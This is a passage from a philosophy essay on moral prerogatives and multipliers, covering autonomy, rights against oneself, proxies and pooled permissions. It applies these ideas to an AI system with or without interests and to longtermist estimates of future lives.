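Michael Slote appealed to autonomy, understood as freedom to choose among a range of permissible acts. According to Lazar, Kagan replied that this only restates the intuition that people have such a choice. Seana Shiffrin argued that without this freedom, people who comply with morality would have no opportunity to "create the content of their lives" or to use capacities for choice that go beyond moral decision.

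White (2017), in *The Centrality of One's Own Life*, disagrees. He imagines a student who would like to study literature but becomes a rural doctor because she believes that anything else would be wrong. Her choice is hard, but he sees no reason to call it less free. She also has to judge how important things such as family, religion and privacy are in order to work out what morality requires, so she still uses her other capacities. Even if Shiffrin is right, her argument requires only that people have enough permissible lives to choose from. A fairly small M might provide enough for someone with many talents but not for someone with few.

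White thinks the real threat to autonomy comes from other people's wills. If everyone were equally responsible for everyone's well-being, a woman's duties would depend on what other people decided to pursue. If her neighbour made it his goal to sail around the world, he would need different help from her than if he had taken up slam poetry. To respect her autonomy, he would have to give her a say in his choice of goal, but then he would no longer be running his own life. White concludes that each person has the primary responsibility for her own well-being, and that others do not in general share it.

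In White's example, someone buying a cinema ticket could also pay for a poorer stranger in the queue, but buys popcorn instead. Under a multiplier, the stranger's benefit counts against buying the popcorn, but at a reduced rate. On White's view, the buyer isn't expected to consider that benefit at all, so the ratio of L to c doesn't matter.

White thinks strangers' welfare matters, so his view still needs a requirement to help in serious cases. His argument is also weaker in those cases. A drowning child needs the same rescue whatever she plans to do with her life, so her choices impose nothing on the rescuer. Dividing responsibility for well-being therefore does not settle how large the prerogative should be in these cases, where its size matters most.

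### Moral status and rights against oneself

Frances Kamm and Seth Lazar both appeal to the status of persons. On Lazar's account, a person's status frees her from having to accept a loss of X units whenever someone else would gain X + 1. This rules out an M of 1, but it is hard to see why it would rule out an M of 1.1. Lazar also limits the prerogative by accepting that people have at least a duty of easy rescue. He calls the question of how much a person must bear for others "fraught and complex" and gives no figure.

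One of Lazar's arguments does bear on cost limits. Many philosophers who reject consequentialism accept that killing one person could be permissible if it saved enough others. Lazar finds it implausible that the well-being of so many people could justify a killing but never require a sacrifice. He argues that if there is some number of lives that would make it permissible to kill one person, there must also be some number that a person is required to die to save. Anyone who agrees can't set the cost limit K as low as the loss of a life, though she could still set it at death by torture.

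Muñoz explains prerogatives with rights against oneself. His explanation comes closer to yielding a number, because he holds that these are the same rights people have against others. A surgeon may not take a woman's kidney without her consent, even if a stranger needs it more, and the woman can cite the same right to justify keeping it.

Kagan's objection to an earlier argument of this kind was that morality might require a person to waive her right whenever doing so would be best. Muñoz grants that morality can require this, for example if she has promised to donate, but he finds it bizarre to suppose that nobody may ever insist on a right.

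If the rights are the same, they should be equally hard to outweigh. Suppose that killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least 100 others, as in Hurka's example. A woman may then refuse to be killed to save 99 people, but not to save 100. This limit is about ten times the one Hurka uses for a prerogative. But it is only as reliable as the figure for killing, and people disagree about that figure at least as much. Muñoz mentions a number only in passing, when he says he would have to donate a kidney if it could save 10,000 lives.

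Rights also permit refusals that no multiplier would permit. Muñoz thinks that a person is sometimes permitted to keep a kidney she would never miss, simply because it is hers. Her c is then 0 and L is a life, so no multiplier could justify her refusal. This conflicts with Kagan's claim that anyone who can save a life at no cost to herself must do so.

The account works less well for the woman who can save either herself or two strangers. Suppose she has the only boat. Her right to it is weak, because others may take it without her permission if they need it to save two lives. The same right against herself is equally weak, so it can't excuse her from using the boat to save the strangers. If she has an excuse, it is that she would die, which is a fact about her interests.

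### An artificial agent with no interests

Suppose an AI system has no interests, so that nothing is good or bad for it. Its sacrifice c is always 0, so M × c is 0 however large M is, even if M rises with the sacrifice. The system also never reaches a cost limit. It must therefore do the impartially better act whenever the alternative would be worse for others on balance.

For example, the system might have to choose between serving humanity and bringing about an outcome in which humanity loses 100 units and other beings gain 101. It has to bring about that outcome unless a restriction or special duty forbids it. Comparative satisficing could allow more, because its allowance depends on the good at stake, not on what the agent gives up.

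Nobody knows whether any existing AI system has interests. Researchers can more easily test for stable preferences, but the results so far are mixed. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' choices fitted a consistent ranking more closely. But in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that the preferences models express vary a great deal with the format of the question. Even perfectly stable preferences would not settle whether a system has interests. A chess program consistently prefers some positions to others, but few people think it is worse off when it loses. A language model's choices might also reflect only what it has learned from human writing.

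### A project that designers installed

Suppose now that the system does have a project, humanity's good. The first premise of Scheffler's argument does not say where projects must come from. People get many of theirs from parents and teachers, and a woman's love of music is no less hers because her mother taught her to play. So a concern that designers trained into a system could count, provided that the system really cares about humanity out of proportion to its impartial value.

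Autonomy is harder to satisfy. White says that an autonomous person's decisions must be independent enough that other people do not dictate them. Such a person also needs opportunities to reflect on the relationships in which she depends on others, and some chance to leave those she finds unacceptable. A system would probably fail this test if it could not question its concern for humanity, but might pass if it could examine that concern and give it up. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether the training that produced the concern had also decided the outcome of the examination.

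Thomas Nagel's view, as Kagan describes it, is less favourable to the system. Nagel distinguished desires that people adopt, such as an ambition to become a pianist, from desires they find themselves with, such as wanting a headache to stop. Roughly, he thought that an adopted desire gives a reason only to the person who has it, while the second kind gives everyone a reason. The system did not adopt its project. If the project belongs with the second kind of desire, everyone has a reason to want it to succeed, but the system has no special reason to favour it.

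Whether frustrating the project is bad for the system depends on what well-being is. If only experiences can be good or bad for someone, it isn't bad for a system that feels nothing. But on Scheffler's own theory, a person's good consists in pursuing a rational plan of life, and on a view like that, frustrating the project might be bad for the system even if it feels nothing.

The loss would still be only one agent's. Suppose the failure of the system's project is as bad for the system as death is for a human being, a loss of 1,000 units. If the multiplier M is 10, the system may let others lose up to 10,000 units, or ten lives, for the sake of the project. If there is only a one in a hundred chance that the system can lose anything, its expected loss c is 10 units and the limit is 100 units, or a tenth of a life. Both limits are tiny compared with the fate of humanity, because c doesn't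 include humanity's own losses.

Designers could raise the limit by building a system that cares more. Two systems facing the same choice might then have different duties only because one company trained its system for greater devotion. Scheffler had to concede that his theory favours murderers who have no conscience. It would be even stranger if a company could enlarge a prerogative to suit its own purposes.

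The other grounds require different things of an artificial agent.

| Ground | What the agent must have | If it has no interests |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over body and time | A body, time or property that belongs to it | It may still have something to withhold |
| Responsibility for one's own well-being | Well-being, and ends of its own | There is nothing for it to be responsible for |
| Moral status | Status that does not depend on its well-being | It has no sacrifice to refuse |
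| Rights against oneself | Rights over its body or labour | It may refuse even though c is 0 |

Rights and authority are therefore the most promising grounds for a prerogative held by a being without interests. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen argues that an individual could have autonomy that merits respect even though it has no welfare. If an AI system were such an individual, it might have rights against itself.

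The system would also need something that belonged to it. A company typically owns or rents the computers on which its system runs, so the system would have only its labour to withhold. If it had a right to its labour, it could spend some of that labour on humanity even when another use would do more good. But a right to one's labour is probably much easier to outweigh than a right to one's kidney. Most people think that a passer-by must spend an hour saving a stranger's life, but few think that he must give up an organ.

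## Using a prerogative on someone else's behalf

A multiplier gives no latitude to an agent that can't lose anything, unless the agent may use someone else's prerogative. The question of whether one may use another's prerogative also arises among human beings. A woman who can't swim may have a prerogative to save herself but be unable to use it unless someone who can swim may use it for her.

### Why a bystander must save the two

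Suppose a woman and two strangers are drowning in different parts of a lake, and a man with a boat can reach either her or the two of them. If she had the boat, she would be allowed to save herself instead of the strangers. Most philosophers think the man must save the two. In *Can't Kant Count?*, Tenenbaum (2023) states the rule that a person who can save either of two groups of strangers without great effort ought to save the larger group, provided that no partiality or other morally relevant consideration applies. Scheffler's rule gives the same answer whatever M is, because the man would lose nothing by saving the two.

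John Taurek denied in 1977 that a bystander must save the larger number. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, set out Taurek's argument using a man called David and five other people, when nobody can save all six. According to the argument, if the choice were David's, he would be permitted to save himself rather than the five. If this is permissible for David, it must be permissible for anyone else, so it can't be true that a bystander ought to save the five. Parfit rejected the step from David to everyone else, because David's permission is agent-relative and depends on the life being his own. He contrasted it with a loss that excuses everybody. Nobody ought to save a stranger's umbrella if someone would die as a result, whoever that person is.

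Most defenders of prerogatives extend them to people close to the agent, so that a father may save his daughter rather than two strangers. One explanation is that her death would be a terrible loss to him and so counts toward c. If it would be as bad for him as dying, an M of 10 lets him save her rather than up to eleven strangers, because his loss counts as ten deaths and hers as one. If each stranger also has a parent who would grieve as much, the limit falls to five.

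*Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* (Lazar 2013) offers an argument of this kind. A parent who would die to save her child prefers death to outliving the child. If morality can't require her to die, it can't require her to bear a loss that she thinks is at least as bad. But the argument doesn't apply to a parent who doesn't care about her child, and Lazar finds it odd to reduce a parent's reasons to what the child contributes to her well-being. He prefers to say that the relationship gives the parent a weighty duty of her own.

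In *Comment on "Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War"*, McMahan allows that a parent might be permitted to do more for her child than the child could do for himself. He is discussing whether she may kill a bystander as a side effect of saving the child, and he thinks a special tie could justify this, if at all, only in the closest relationships, not between neighbours. If the same is true of rescues, a person can use her prerogative only on behalf of the few people closest to her.

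### Passing the permission to a proxy

A person with no devoted relative might appoint somebody instead. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, defines proxy agency as the capacity of an agent to act through another, as when a landlord sells his property through an estate agent or a jury announces its verdict through a foreperson. The person who appoints the proxy is called the principal.

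In the starting case of "Vesting Agent-Relative Permissions in a Proxy" (Bazargan-Forward 2018), you are drowning along with two strangers and may save yourself instead of them. Bazargan-Forward argues that you can vest this permission in a third party, who may then save you instead of the strangers, even though this would otherwise be wrong for her. The obvious difficulty is that the permission refers by definition to one particular person. It lets you give extra weight to your own well-being, which is not the proxy's own.

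A prerogative refers to a particular person, but this does not by itself prevent someone else from using it on her behalf. A shareholder's right to vote is a right to cast the votes attached to her own shares, yet she can send a proxy to the meeting. The reference to her determines who holds the right and leaves open whether someone else may exercise it with her agreement.

Lazar argues that a person who is permitted to do something has the power to authorise someone else to do it on her behalf, and that once he agrees, he has the same permission. His example is a creditor who sends a bailiff to collect a debt. Without the creditor's authorisation, the bailiff would be "just some guy trying to take your car". Lazar grants that some reasons can't be handed over, because only one person can satisfy them. A father who has a reason to look after his son himself, for example, can't satisfy it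 by hiring a nanny. But when lives are at stake, what matters is that somebody protects them.

Lazar applies this to a village of a hundred families. Marauders attack with innocent people tied to their horses as shields, so the villagers can't defend themselves without risking harm to the innocent. The duty to protect his own family is part of what justifies each villager in fighting. After the raid, the villagers appoint their best fighters as a militia. Lazar thinks that when the marauders return, whatever justified the villagers in fighting also justifies the militia, since the villagers have only found a more reliable way of doing the same thing.

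He adds that it would be unfair if only strong people could protect those they love. Prerogatives raise the same problem. If nobody could use a prerogative on another person's behalf, a good swimmer would be allowed to save himself rather than two strangers, but a paralysed woman with just as much to lose could not have a rescuer do the same for her.

Vesting would not give the proxy a larger permission than the principal had, so he may let no more strangers die than the woman was permitted to. If she had promised to put the strangers' safety before her own, she would have no permission to pass on. She can also take the permission back. If she asks him to save the two strangers, he no longer has an excuse for saving her instead.

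Vesting could leave nothing of the bystander rule. A drowning person can always shout to the man in the boat that he may act for her, and if that is enough, his duty to save the two others ends as soon as he agrees. The best reply is that he isn't free to agree, because he already has a duty to save the two and can't escape it by agreeing to act for someone else. An appointment made the day before, when nobody was in danger, is different because he had no such duty yet. This reply makes the timing of the appointment important, and it doesn't settle how far a rich person may go in hiring rescuers who will ignore everybody else.

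Vesting may also permit too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, some philosophers think that a person in the path of a runaway trolley may divert it onto a track where it will kill a bystander, although a third party may not. If she can vest that permission in someone else, she may hire that person to kill the bystander for her. Anyone who finds this unacceptable must either deny that she may divert the trolley herself or explain why permissions to withhold help can be vested in others but permissions to harm cannot.

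Whether a prerogative can pass to someone else also depends on why people have one. Rights over a boat or a body pass easily, because owners can lend their boats and patients can authorise surgeons. Scheffler's reason for prerogatives is that people care about their own projects out of proportion to the projects' impartial value. This does not obviously apply to a hired rescuer who cares about the woman no more than about anyone else. One could answer that she has this concern and the rescuer is acting on it for her.

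Lazar's own reason for limiting duties to help is harder to extend. He argues that a duty to sacrifice oneself turns a person into a means to the general good, because the people she saves get a benefit they could not have had without her. But when the man in the boat saves the two, he doesn't use the woman, since they would have been just as safe if she had never been in the lake. On this reasoning, she has a complaint only if the rescue uses something of hers, such as her boat. A proxy could then refuse to give up what belongs to his principal, but he would have no special permission over what is his own.

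### Adding many prerogatives together

Suppose the proxy can save either the woman and her friend or a group of strangers, and M is 10. If only the woman has appointed him, he may count her life ten times and her friend's once, so he may let up to eleven strangers die. If both have appointed him and their permissions add up, the limit is twenty.

The difference grows with the size of the group. The figures in this example are only illustrative, and the calculation is not Bazargan-Forward's or Lazar's. Suppose an AI system can either serve humanity or bring about an impartially better outcome in which each of eight billion people loses one unit. Let L be the total loss to everyone outside humanity if the system serves humanity. If the system uses nobody's prerogative, it may serve humanity only if L is at most eight billion units. Each prerogative it may use raises that limit by M − 1 units,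 which is nine when M is 10.

| Whose prerogative the system may use | Largest permissible L |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | 8,000,000,000 |
| One person's | 8,000,000,009 |
| A million people's | 8,009,000,000 |
| Six billion people's | 62,000,000,000 |
| Everybody's | 80,000,000,000 |

One person's prerogative makes almost no difference, even with a larger M. With an M of 1,000, the figure in the second row rises to 8,000,000,999, while the figure in the last row rises to 8 trillion. If the person may also give full extra weight to four close relatives, an M of 10 adds 45 units instead of nine. Lazar says he can't decide whether a person would have to die to save twenty or thirty others, or only to save many thousands. For a group this large, that uncertainty matters only if prerogatives can be pooled.

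Even if all eight billion people appointed the system, the limit might not be 80 billion. If each person passes on a weight, so that the system may count her unit up to ten times, the weights add up to 80 billion. But on Lazar's account of authorisation in the 2013 paper, a person passes on a permission to do something she could have done herself. No single person may protect humanity's eight billion units at a loss of 80 billion to others, because she may count her own unit up to ten times but everyone else's only once. On this account, the limit would stay at 8,000,000,009 however many people agreed.

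The result is the same if humanity acts without a proxy. Suppose all eight billion people can protect themselves only by pressing a button at the same time, which costs outsiders 80 billion units. If everyone else presses, the last person to decide can keep her own unit only by leaving everyone else about 72 billion units worse off on balance. Scheffler's rule lets her allow a loss of only ten units. So if people who act together are judged one by one, each may allow no greater loss to others than if she acted alone.

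The argument for pooling is stronger if each person could protect her own stake separately. Suppose each of eight billion people has a button that saves her one unit and makes outsiders lose ten. Under Scheffler's rule each may press her button, and if all of them do, outsiders lose 80 billion units. It would be strange if they were each allowed to do this but could not ask one agent to do it for all of them. The village is such a case, because the militia does for each family what that family could have done for itself.

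Someone who opposes pooling can reply that the system makes a single choice. No particular ten units of the outsiders' loss are incurred for any particular person's unit, so there aren't eight billion separate acts for people to delegate. The disagreement seems to depend on whether a prerogative protects a person's interests wherever they are at stake, which would support pooling, or excuses particular acts, which would not.

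Lazar's later work fits the more generous reading. In *Authorization and The Morality of War* (2016), he argues that authorisation transfers reasons from the members of a community to those who fight for it, so some wars may be proportionate only because democracies fight them. The permissible loss to outsiders in the table also rises with the number of people who have authorised the agent.

Parry (2017) describes an increasingly influential "reductivist" approach, on which the morality of war consists solely of the principles that govern violence between private individuals. Reductivists therefore reject any special role for authority. A reductivist could still accept pooling, but only if the woman and her friend could also pool their permissions in the boat case. The state, or humanity, would have no further power to create a permission that its members lacked.

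### People who refuse and people who cannot consent

If authorisation transfers a prerogative, people have to authorise this particular use of it. A landlord who hires an agent to sell his house has not authorised her to spread lies about the neighbours' houses. Similarly, a person who uses an AI system to write letters has not asked it to prefer her interests to the greater interests of other beings.

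Some people would refuse, perhaps because they believe that the impartially better outcome should come about or because they don't want an AI system to act for them. In the philosophy of self-defence, several theorists hold that the victim's will constrains those who would defend her. *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention* calls this constraint the Consent Requirement. It is more reasonable for a person's refusal to remove only her own extra weight, because if the requirement applied to the whole group, one refusal could stop the system from protecting everyone else. The limit then falls by nine units for each person who refuses, so if two billion refuse and six billion agree, it is 62 billion.

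She might also ask the system to leave out her unit, which would lower the limit by ten. If a person may sacrifice her own good for others, and can vest a permission to favour herself, she could presumably vest a permission to sacrifice herself too. But nobody can give up another person's unit, so even if a large majority favoured sacrifice, the system would still have to count the losses of the rest.

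Lazar mentions the view that the need for common defence justifies forcing outliers to join a political community. This might justify taxing them to pay for the militia. It does not follow that the militia may act on their permissions, because a prerogative is optional, and declining to use it does not transfer it to anyone else.

Children have neither agreed nor refused. Their parents' consent can perhaps cover them, since a parent's prerogative already covers losses to her child. If two billion of the eight are children, and every child has a parent who appoints the system, the limit returns to 80 billion. The system would have to count each child's unit ten times in total, not ten times for each parent. Unless a guardian could act for them, orphans would add only their own unit, so their interests would weigh less than other children's. That is hard to accept, and it gives defenders of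 pooling a reason to look for a condition weaker than actual consent.

Hypothetical consent might allow a proxy to use a child's prerogative, since most children would presumably agree to be protected if they could understand the question. But consent both protects the principal from things she would not want done in her name and gives the proxy a permission he would otherwise lack. Knowing what a child would want is enough for the first purpose, but perhaps not for the second. For example, even if a creditor is certain to hire a bailiff tomorrow to take a debtor's car, a stranger has no permission to take it today.

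The difficulty is greater for people who don't exist yet, because they haven't consented and most have no living parent to consent for them. Suppose the eight billion living people each lose one unit, and so do 72 billion people who will live later. If only the living can vest their prerogatives, the limit is 80 billion units plus nine more for each living person, or 152 billion. That is 1.9 times humanity's total loss, instead of the ten times it would be if everyone could vest theirs. As the share of the loss that falls on future people grows, the effective multiplier approaches 1, even if every living person agrees.

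### What designers may do for themselves

People who build a system have their own prerogatives and may use them when deciding what to build. Suppose the woman owns a rescue boat that steers itself, and she programs it to come to her first. If she is later drowning along with two strangers, the boat will save her. We have to assess her act of programming the boat, since the boat made no choice and needs no permission. Her prerogative covers that act, just as it would have covered steering the boat by hand.

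The designers of an AI system could reason in the same way. If they build one that favours humanity, they protect themselves along with everyone else. But their prerogatives are small compared with what is at stake. If a thousand designers each have one unit to lose, pooling their prerogatives raises the limit on L to only 8,000,009,000. If building an impartial system would ruin them, each would lose 1,000 units, as much as by dying. Their combined loss would then be a million units, and counting it ten times would raise the limit to about 8.01 billion.

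To claim much more than this, they would have to act for the rest of humanity, which would require the same consent that any other proxy needs. A company that builds a system for its customers has at most its customers' permission, and only for uses they have agreed to.

Building the system early doesn't enlarge the designers' permission. If there is only one chance in a thousand that it will ever face such a choice, the expected losses to the designers and to outsiders are both a thousandth of what they would be if the choice were certain. With a constant multiplier M, the verdict is the same in both cases.

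The designers' permission may also not cover what the system does later. A self-steering boat only carries out its owner's decision, but a system that can recognise moral reasons and act on them makes its own decision. Suppose the woman hires a sailor instead of programming a boat, and tells him to come to her first. Her prerogative permits her to give the instruction, but whether he may follow it when he sees two strangers drowning depends on whether he can act as her proxy. Similarly, people might be permitted to build a system that favours humanity even if the system would act wrongly by favouring it.

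## When the good at stake for others is astronomically large

However large a finite multiplier is, enough good for others can outweigh any sacrifice. With a multiplier of a million, for example, a woman must die to save a million and one strangers. Such a multiplier would excuse nearly everyone in ordinary rescues, since hardly anyone can save that many people. But some acts may affect whether humanity survives, and far more than a million people could live in the future.

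### Estimates of how many people could live

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Nick Bostrom estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. He assumed that ten billion people could live around an average star and that our local supercluster of galaxies has about ten trillion (10^13) stars. On those assumptions, humanity loses about 10^14 potential lives for each second of delay. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10^29 per second.

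Bostrom's more cautious 2013 estimate leaves out space travel. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and always has at least a billion inhabitants, at least 10^16 people are still to come. About 100 billion people have ever lived, according to an estimate cited in Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021). Newberry's own estimate is around 10^30 expected future lives, or around 10^28 for someone very pessimistic about settling space.

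Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, use six of Newberry's scenarios.

| Where people live | Future lives without digital minds | Future lives with digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| The solar system | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| The Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^45 |

The largest scenarios dominate any average of these figures. Even a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives to the expected total. Greaves and MacAskill use 10^24 as their main estimate, but also test their argument with 10^18 and 10^14. The lowest figure excludes space settlement and digital minds.

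### The price of a larger multiplier

Mogensen, in *Moral demands and the far future*, applies these numbers to Scheffler's rule. If 10^16 people could still live, an act that lowers the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10^-8) saves 100 million lives on average. Under the rule, a woman who could achieve this by dying may refuse only if her own life counts at least 100 million times as much as a stranger's.

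She could claim a larger multiplier. With an M of 10^15, she may save herself rather than 10^15 other people. But she may also let a million people die to avoid a loss worth a billionth of a life, about two and a half seconds of an eighty-year lifespan. If a headache counts as 1 unit and a life as 1,000, she may let a trillion people die to avoid a headache.

The table shows how large M must be for her to permissibly refuse to die for the same small reduction in risk, and what an M of that size would permit when she has only two and a half seconds to lose.

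| Expected future lives | Lives saved on average | M she needs | Deaths she may allow to save 2.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10^6 | 10^6 | None |
| 10^16 | 10^8 | 10^8 | None |
| 10^18 | 10^10 | 10^10 | 10 |
| 10^24 | 10^16 | 10^16 | 10 million |
| 10^30 | 10^22 | 10^22 | 10 trillion |

Mogensen considers the reply that nobody can tell from a multiplier's size alone whether it is unreasonable. On this view, if a smaller M would require people to die for a barely perceptible reduction in risk, perhaps the larger one is right. He answers that, on one of Bostrom's more expansive estimates, M must exceed 10^20 to excuse people from such deaths. A person would then have no duty to accept a risk of death much smaller than that of an ordinary drive to the supermarket, even to save billions of people. Greaves and MacAskill put the risk of dying on a 500-mile drive at one in a million.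 At that rate, a person could refuse to drive 65 metres to save eight billion strangers.

A multiplier that rises with the sacrifice avoids some of this, because it can be small for a headache and enormous for a life. Suppose M is 5 for a headache and 10^15 for a life, and grows by the same factor each time the sacrifice doubles. That factor is about 27, so the multiplier for losing both legs, a loss of 400 units, is about 13 trillion. She may then let about five trillion people die to keep her legs. To avoid the problem, a rule must either make the stakes irrelevant beyond some point, as a cost limit does, or let the permitted loss grow with them, as comparative satisficing does.

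Elizabeth Ashford attributes utilitarianism's extreme demands to the emergency of widespread poverty, which suggests that they would ease in a fairer world. Mogensen argues that they would not, using a simple economic model in which everyone within a generation is equally rich. In the model, savings earn 4%, the annual risk of extinction is 0.1%, and a given percentage increase in consumption is equally valuable to rich and poor generations. Utilitarianism then requires people to save about 97.5% of what they produce. Some economists object that the figure falls substantially if productivity also grows for reasons other than saving. Mogensen replies that it could fall a long way and still seem excessive. A more realistic estimate was as high as 50%.

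The other is Murphy's principle that nobody has to do more than what her share would be if everyone did theirs. It reduces what a donor owes to famine relief, because most people give little. But it does not lower the 97.5%, which already assumes that every generation does its share. If later generations were going to squander the savings, there would be less reason to save, so the demands of the far future are greatest when everyone complies.

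### The stakes-sensitivity argument

Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today. They first argue that the best options in those decisions are the ones that are best for the far future. This doesn't show that anyone has a duty to choose them, since a person might have a prerogative to do something else. Their argument that she has no such prerogative has two premises.

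1. When the stakes are very high, the agent would violate no serious restriction, and her prerogatives are comparatively minor, she ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important decisions facing people today are like this.

So in those decisions, people ought to choose an option that is close to the best, and therefore close to the best for the far future.

The first premise allows that some permissions hold whatever the stakes, such as a permission to save one's own child. Greaves and MacAskill support the premise with the example of wartime, when people plausibly lose their usual freedom to consume luxuries, live with their families and even avoid serious risks to their lives.

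The second premise depends on estimates of how many lives money can save. Mosquito nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. Greaves and MacAskill assume that there is at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. On their lowest estimate of future lives, each $100 then saves 100 lives on average, and on their main estimate it saves a trillion. They admit they have no hard evidence for these figures. If both the risk and the share removed were only 0.001%, and there were only 10^14 future lives, $100 would save 0.001 lives and nets would save more, but they consider that combination unreasonable.

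If a donor has already decided how much to give, switching to another cause is a small sacrifice. Suppose he would be 5 units less satisfied if he gave his $10,000 to AI safety instead of bed nets. On the lowest estimate, the gift to AI safety would save 10,000 lives instead of 2.5, so others lose almost ten million units if he chooses nets. He may choose nets only if M is at least about two million.

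It is harder to say how much he must give in total. With an M of 10, as long as $100 saves 100 lives, he must keep giving until the next $100 would make him 10,000 units worse off, which is ten times as bad as dying. Greaves and MacAskill say only that, even if there is an absolute cap on required sacrifice, society and most people in rich countries are far from reaching it. That is probably true, but if their estimates are right, only a cap or a vastly larger multiplier keeps him from having to give everything he has.

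### Critics who deny that high stakes create the duty

Charlotte Unruh rejects the first premise in "Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best". She thinks it assumes that beneficence is a general duty to do as much good as possible, which prerogatives then reduce. On her view, the duty is limited from the start. People should help others often enough, and prerogatives give them latitude in how they do it. Saving resources for the future is therefore only one of many ways to help.

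Richard Yetter Chappell's *In defense of stakes sensitivity* replies with the case of a man whose finger rests on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning person. He can't decently refuse to press it on the grounds that his cause is music. If a second button would support the arts, and only one of the two will work, some people may think he is free to choose the arts. But if the first button would prevent a genocide instead of a drowning, he must press it.

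Chappell is right about acts that cost nothing, and Unruh could accept a duty of easy rescue without accepting a general duty to do the most good. Chappell's fallback claim is that good people want to make the best choice even when it isn't a duty. This may be true, but it is compatible with prerogatives.

Other critics question whether small claims add up. L is a sum, so a tiny loss to each of 10^16 people can exceed the loss of the woman's life. On non-aggregative views, very small benefits to individuals do not count against a much larger loss, however many people would receive them. Karri Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism conflicts with these views and with partially aggregative ones, which add up some claims but not others. He traces the conflict to the first premise and thinks longtermists would do better to argue against these views than to accommodate them.

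A fully non-aggregative view makes the prerogative too large. It compares the woman's death with one stranger's death at a time, so she never has to die, however many strangers she could save. A partially aggregative view does better because it can add up claims close in size to hers and ignore the rest. With an M of 10, she must still die to save eleven strangers. But she may refuse to die to give each of 10^16 people an extra 10^-8 chance of living, because each of their claims is far smaller than hers.

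This result depends on when we discount for probability. If humanity dies out, each person who would have lived misses a whole life, not a hundred-millionth of one. So a critic must discount each person's claim by its probability before asking whether it is large enough to count. Greaves and MacAskill object that this would excuse too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could do almost nothing for any particular person, yet they think that in at least some such cases the agent clearly has a duty. They concede that these cases may differ from a choice between the near and far future, because none involves giving up the chance to save many identified people.

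### Whether people who never exist can lose anything

So far L has included people who would never live if humanity died out. Total utilitarianism gives their potential well-being the same weight as anyone else's. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and nobody is worse off for never having existed. The strictest version of this view counts only people who will exist whatever the agent does.

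On an intermediate view, the Axiological Asymmetry, adding a happy life makes an outcome neither better nor worse, but adding a miserable life makes it worse. The table compares the three views, assuming that eight billion people are alive, that 10^16 more could follow, and that the woman refuses to die to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 10^-8. It counts each early death as the loss of a whole life.

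| View | What extinction would take away | L if she refuses | M she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Living people's lives and all the lives to come | About 100 million lives | About 100 million |
| Person-affecting | Living people's lives | 80 lives | 80 |
| Asymmetry | Living people's lives, minus the misery it would prevent | Less than 80 lives | Less than 80 |

On a person-affecting view, then, the size of an ordinary multiplier M matters again, because she must die if M is 10 but may refuse if M is 100.

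The Asymmetry does not make the far future unimportant, however. Mogensen uses the example of Tay-Sachs disease, whose infantile form gives children lives of overwhelming suffering. If one in 320,000 of 10^16 future children had it, more than 30 billion would have such lives. Preventing a third of those cases would spare more children than there are people alive today. An agent who must make a sacrifice to prevent them faces an L almost as large as on the total view.

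On average utilitarianism, the number of future people matters only if it changes how well off people are on average. Suppose that a trillion people will ever live, and that all of them have a well-being of 10 except 1,000 who are ill and have 0. Curing the sick would add 10,000 units of well-being, while making the lives of the last 900 billion people 1% better would add 90 billion. A chance of about one in nine million of improving those later lives is therefore as good as curing the sick for certain. But if extinction prevented lives that would only have been average, their absence would be no loss on this view.

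In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen uses the non-identity problem to challenge the stakes-sensitivity argument. Large changes in policy affect who meets whom and when they have children, so a better future will usually contain different people from a worse one. The better-off people do not gain from the policy, since they would not have existed without it. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, Mogensen thinks raising well-being in this impersonal way may be best without being obligatory. In one of his cases, Hiroko can have either a mildly happy child or no child. Few people think she does wrong by having none.

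Greaves and MacAskill reply that this proves too much. Most of the expected damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who they are. If benefits to such people can't create duties, present governments would seem to have little duty to act on climate change. This is a good objection to ignoring all effects on future people. But people will live through climate damage, whereas after extinction nobody would exist to be badly off. Someone could therefore accept a duty to leave a decent world to whoever comes next without accepting a duty to make sure that anyone does.

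Chappell denies that possible people are too abstract to care about. A couple can decide not to conceive a child who would have a miserable life, and do so for that child's sake, even though the child then never exists. He sees no principled reason why people could not also create a happy life for the sake of the person who would live it. A defender of the Asymmetry can reply that conceiving the miserable child creates someone who suffers from the choice, while not conceiving the happy child leaves nobody to suffer from it. Chappell's argument therefore shows that concern for possible people makes sense, but not that anyone loses when a possible person is never born.

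The answer also affects Sobel's objection that people who complain about consequentialism's demands overlook what others lose when nobody helps. Mogensen points out that the objection is much weaker when the people in need of help would otherwise never exist. If utilitarianism requires donors to improve the far future instead, the people who lose are the poor alive now, who would have received the money.

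### Tiny chances of enormous gains

These calculations also assume that a small chance of saving many lives is worth as much as saving the average number for certain. Greaves and MacAskill test this assumption with a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The second option saves a million people on average but almost certainly saves nobody. It seems at least permissible to save the 1,000.

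If so, we might ignore chances below some cutoff, such as one in a million. The woman who could reduce the risk of extinction by 10^-8 would then have an L of 0, so she would need no multiplier to justify refusing to die. The cutoff changes the value of the outcome, not the weight she gives herself, so even a strict consequentialist could use it.

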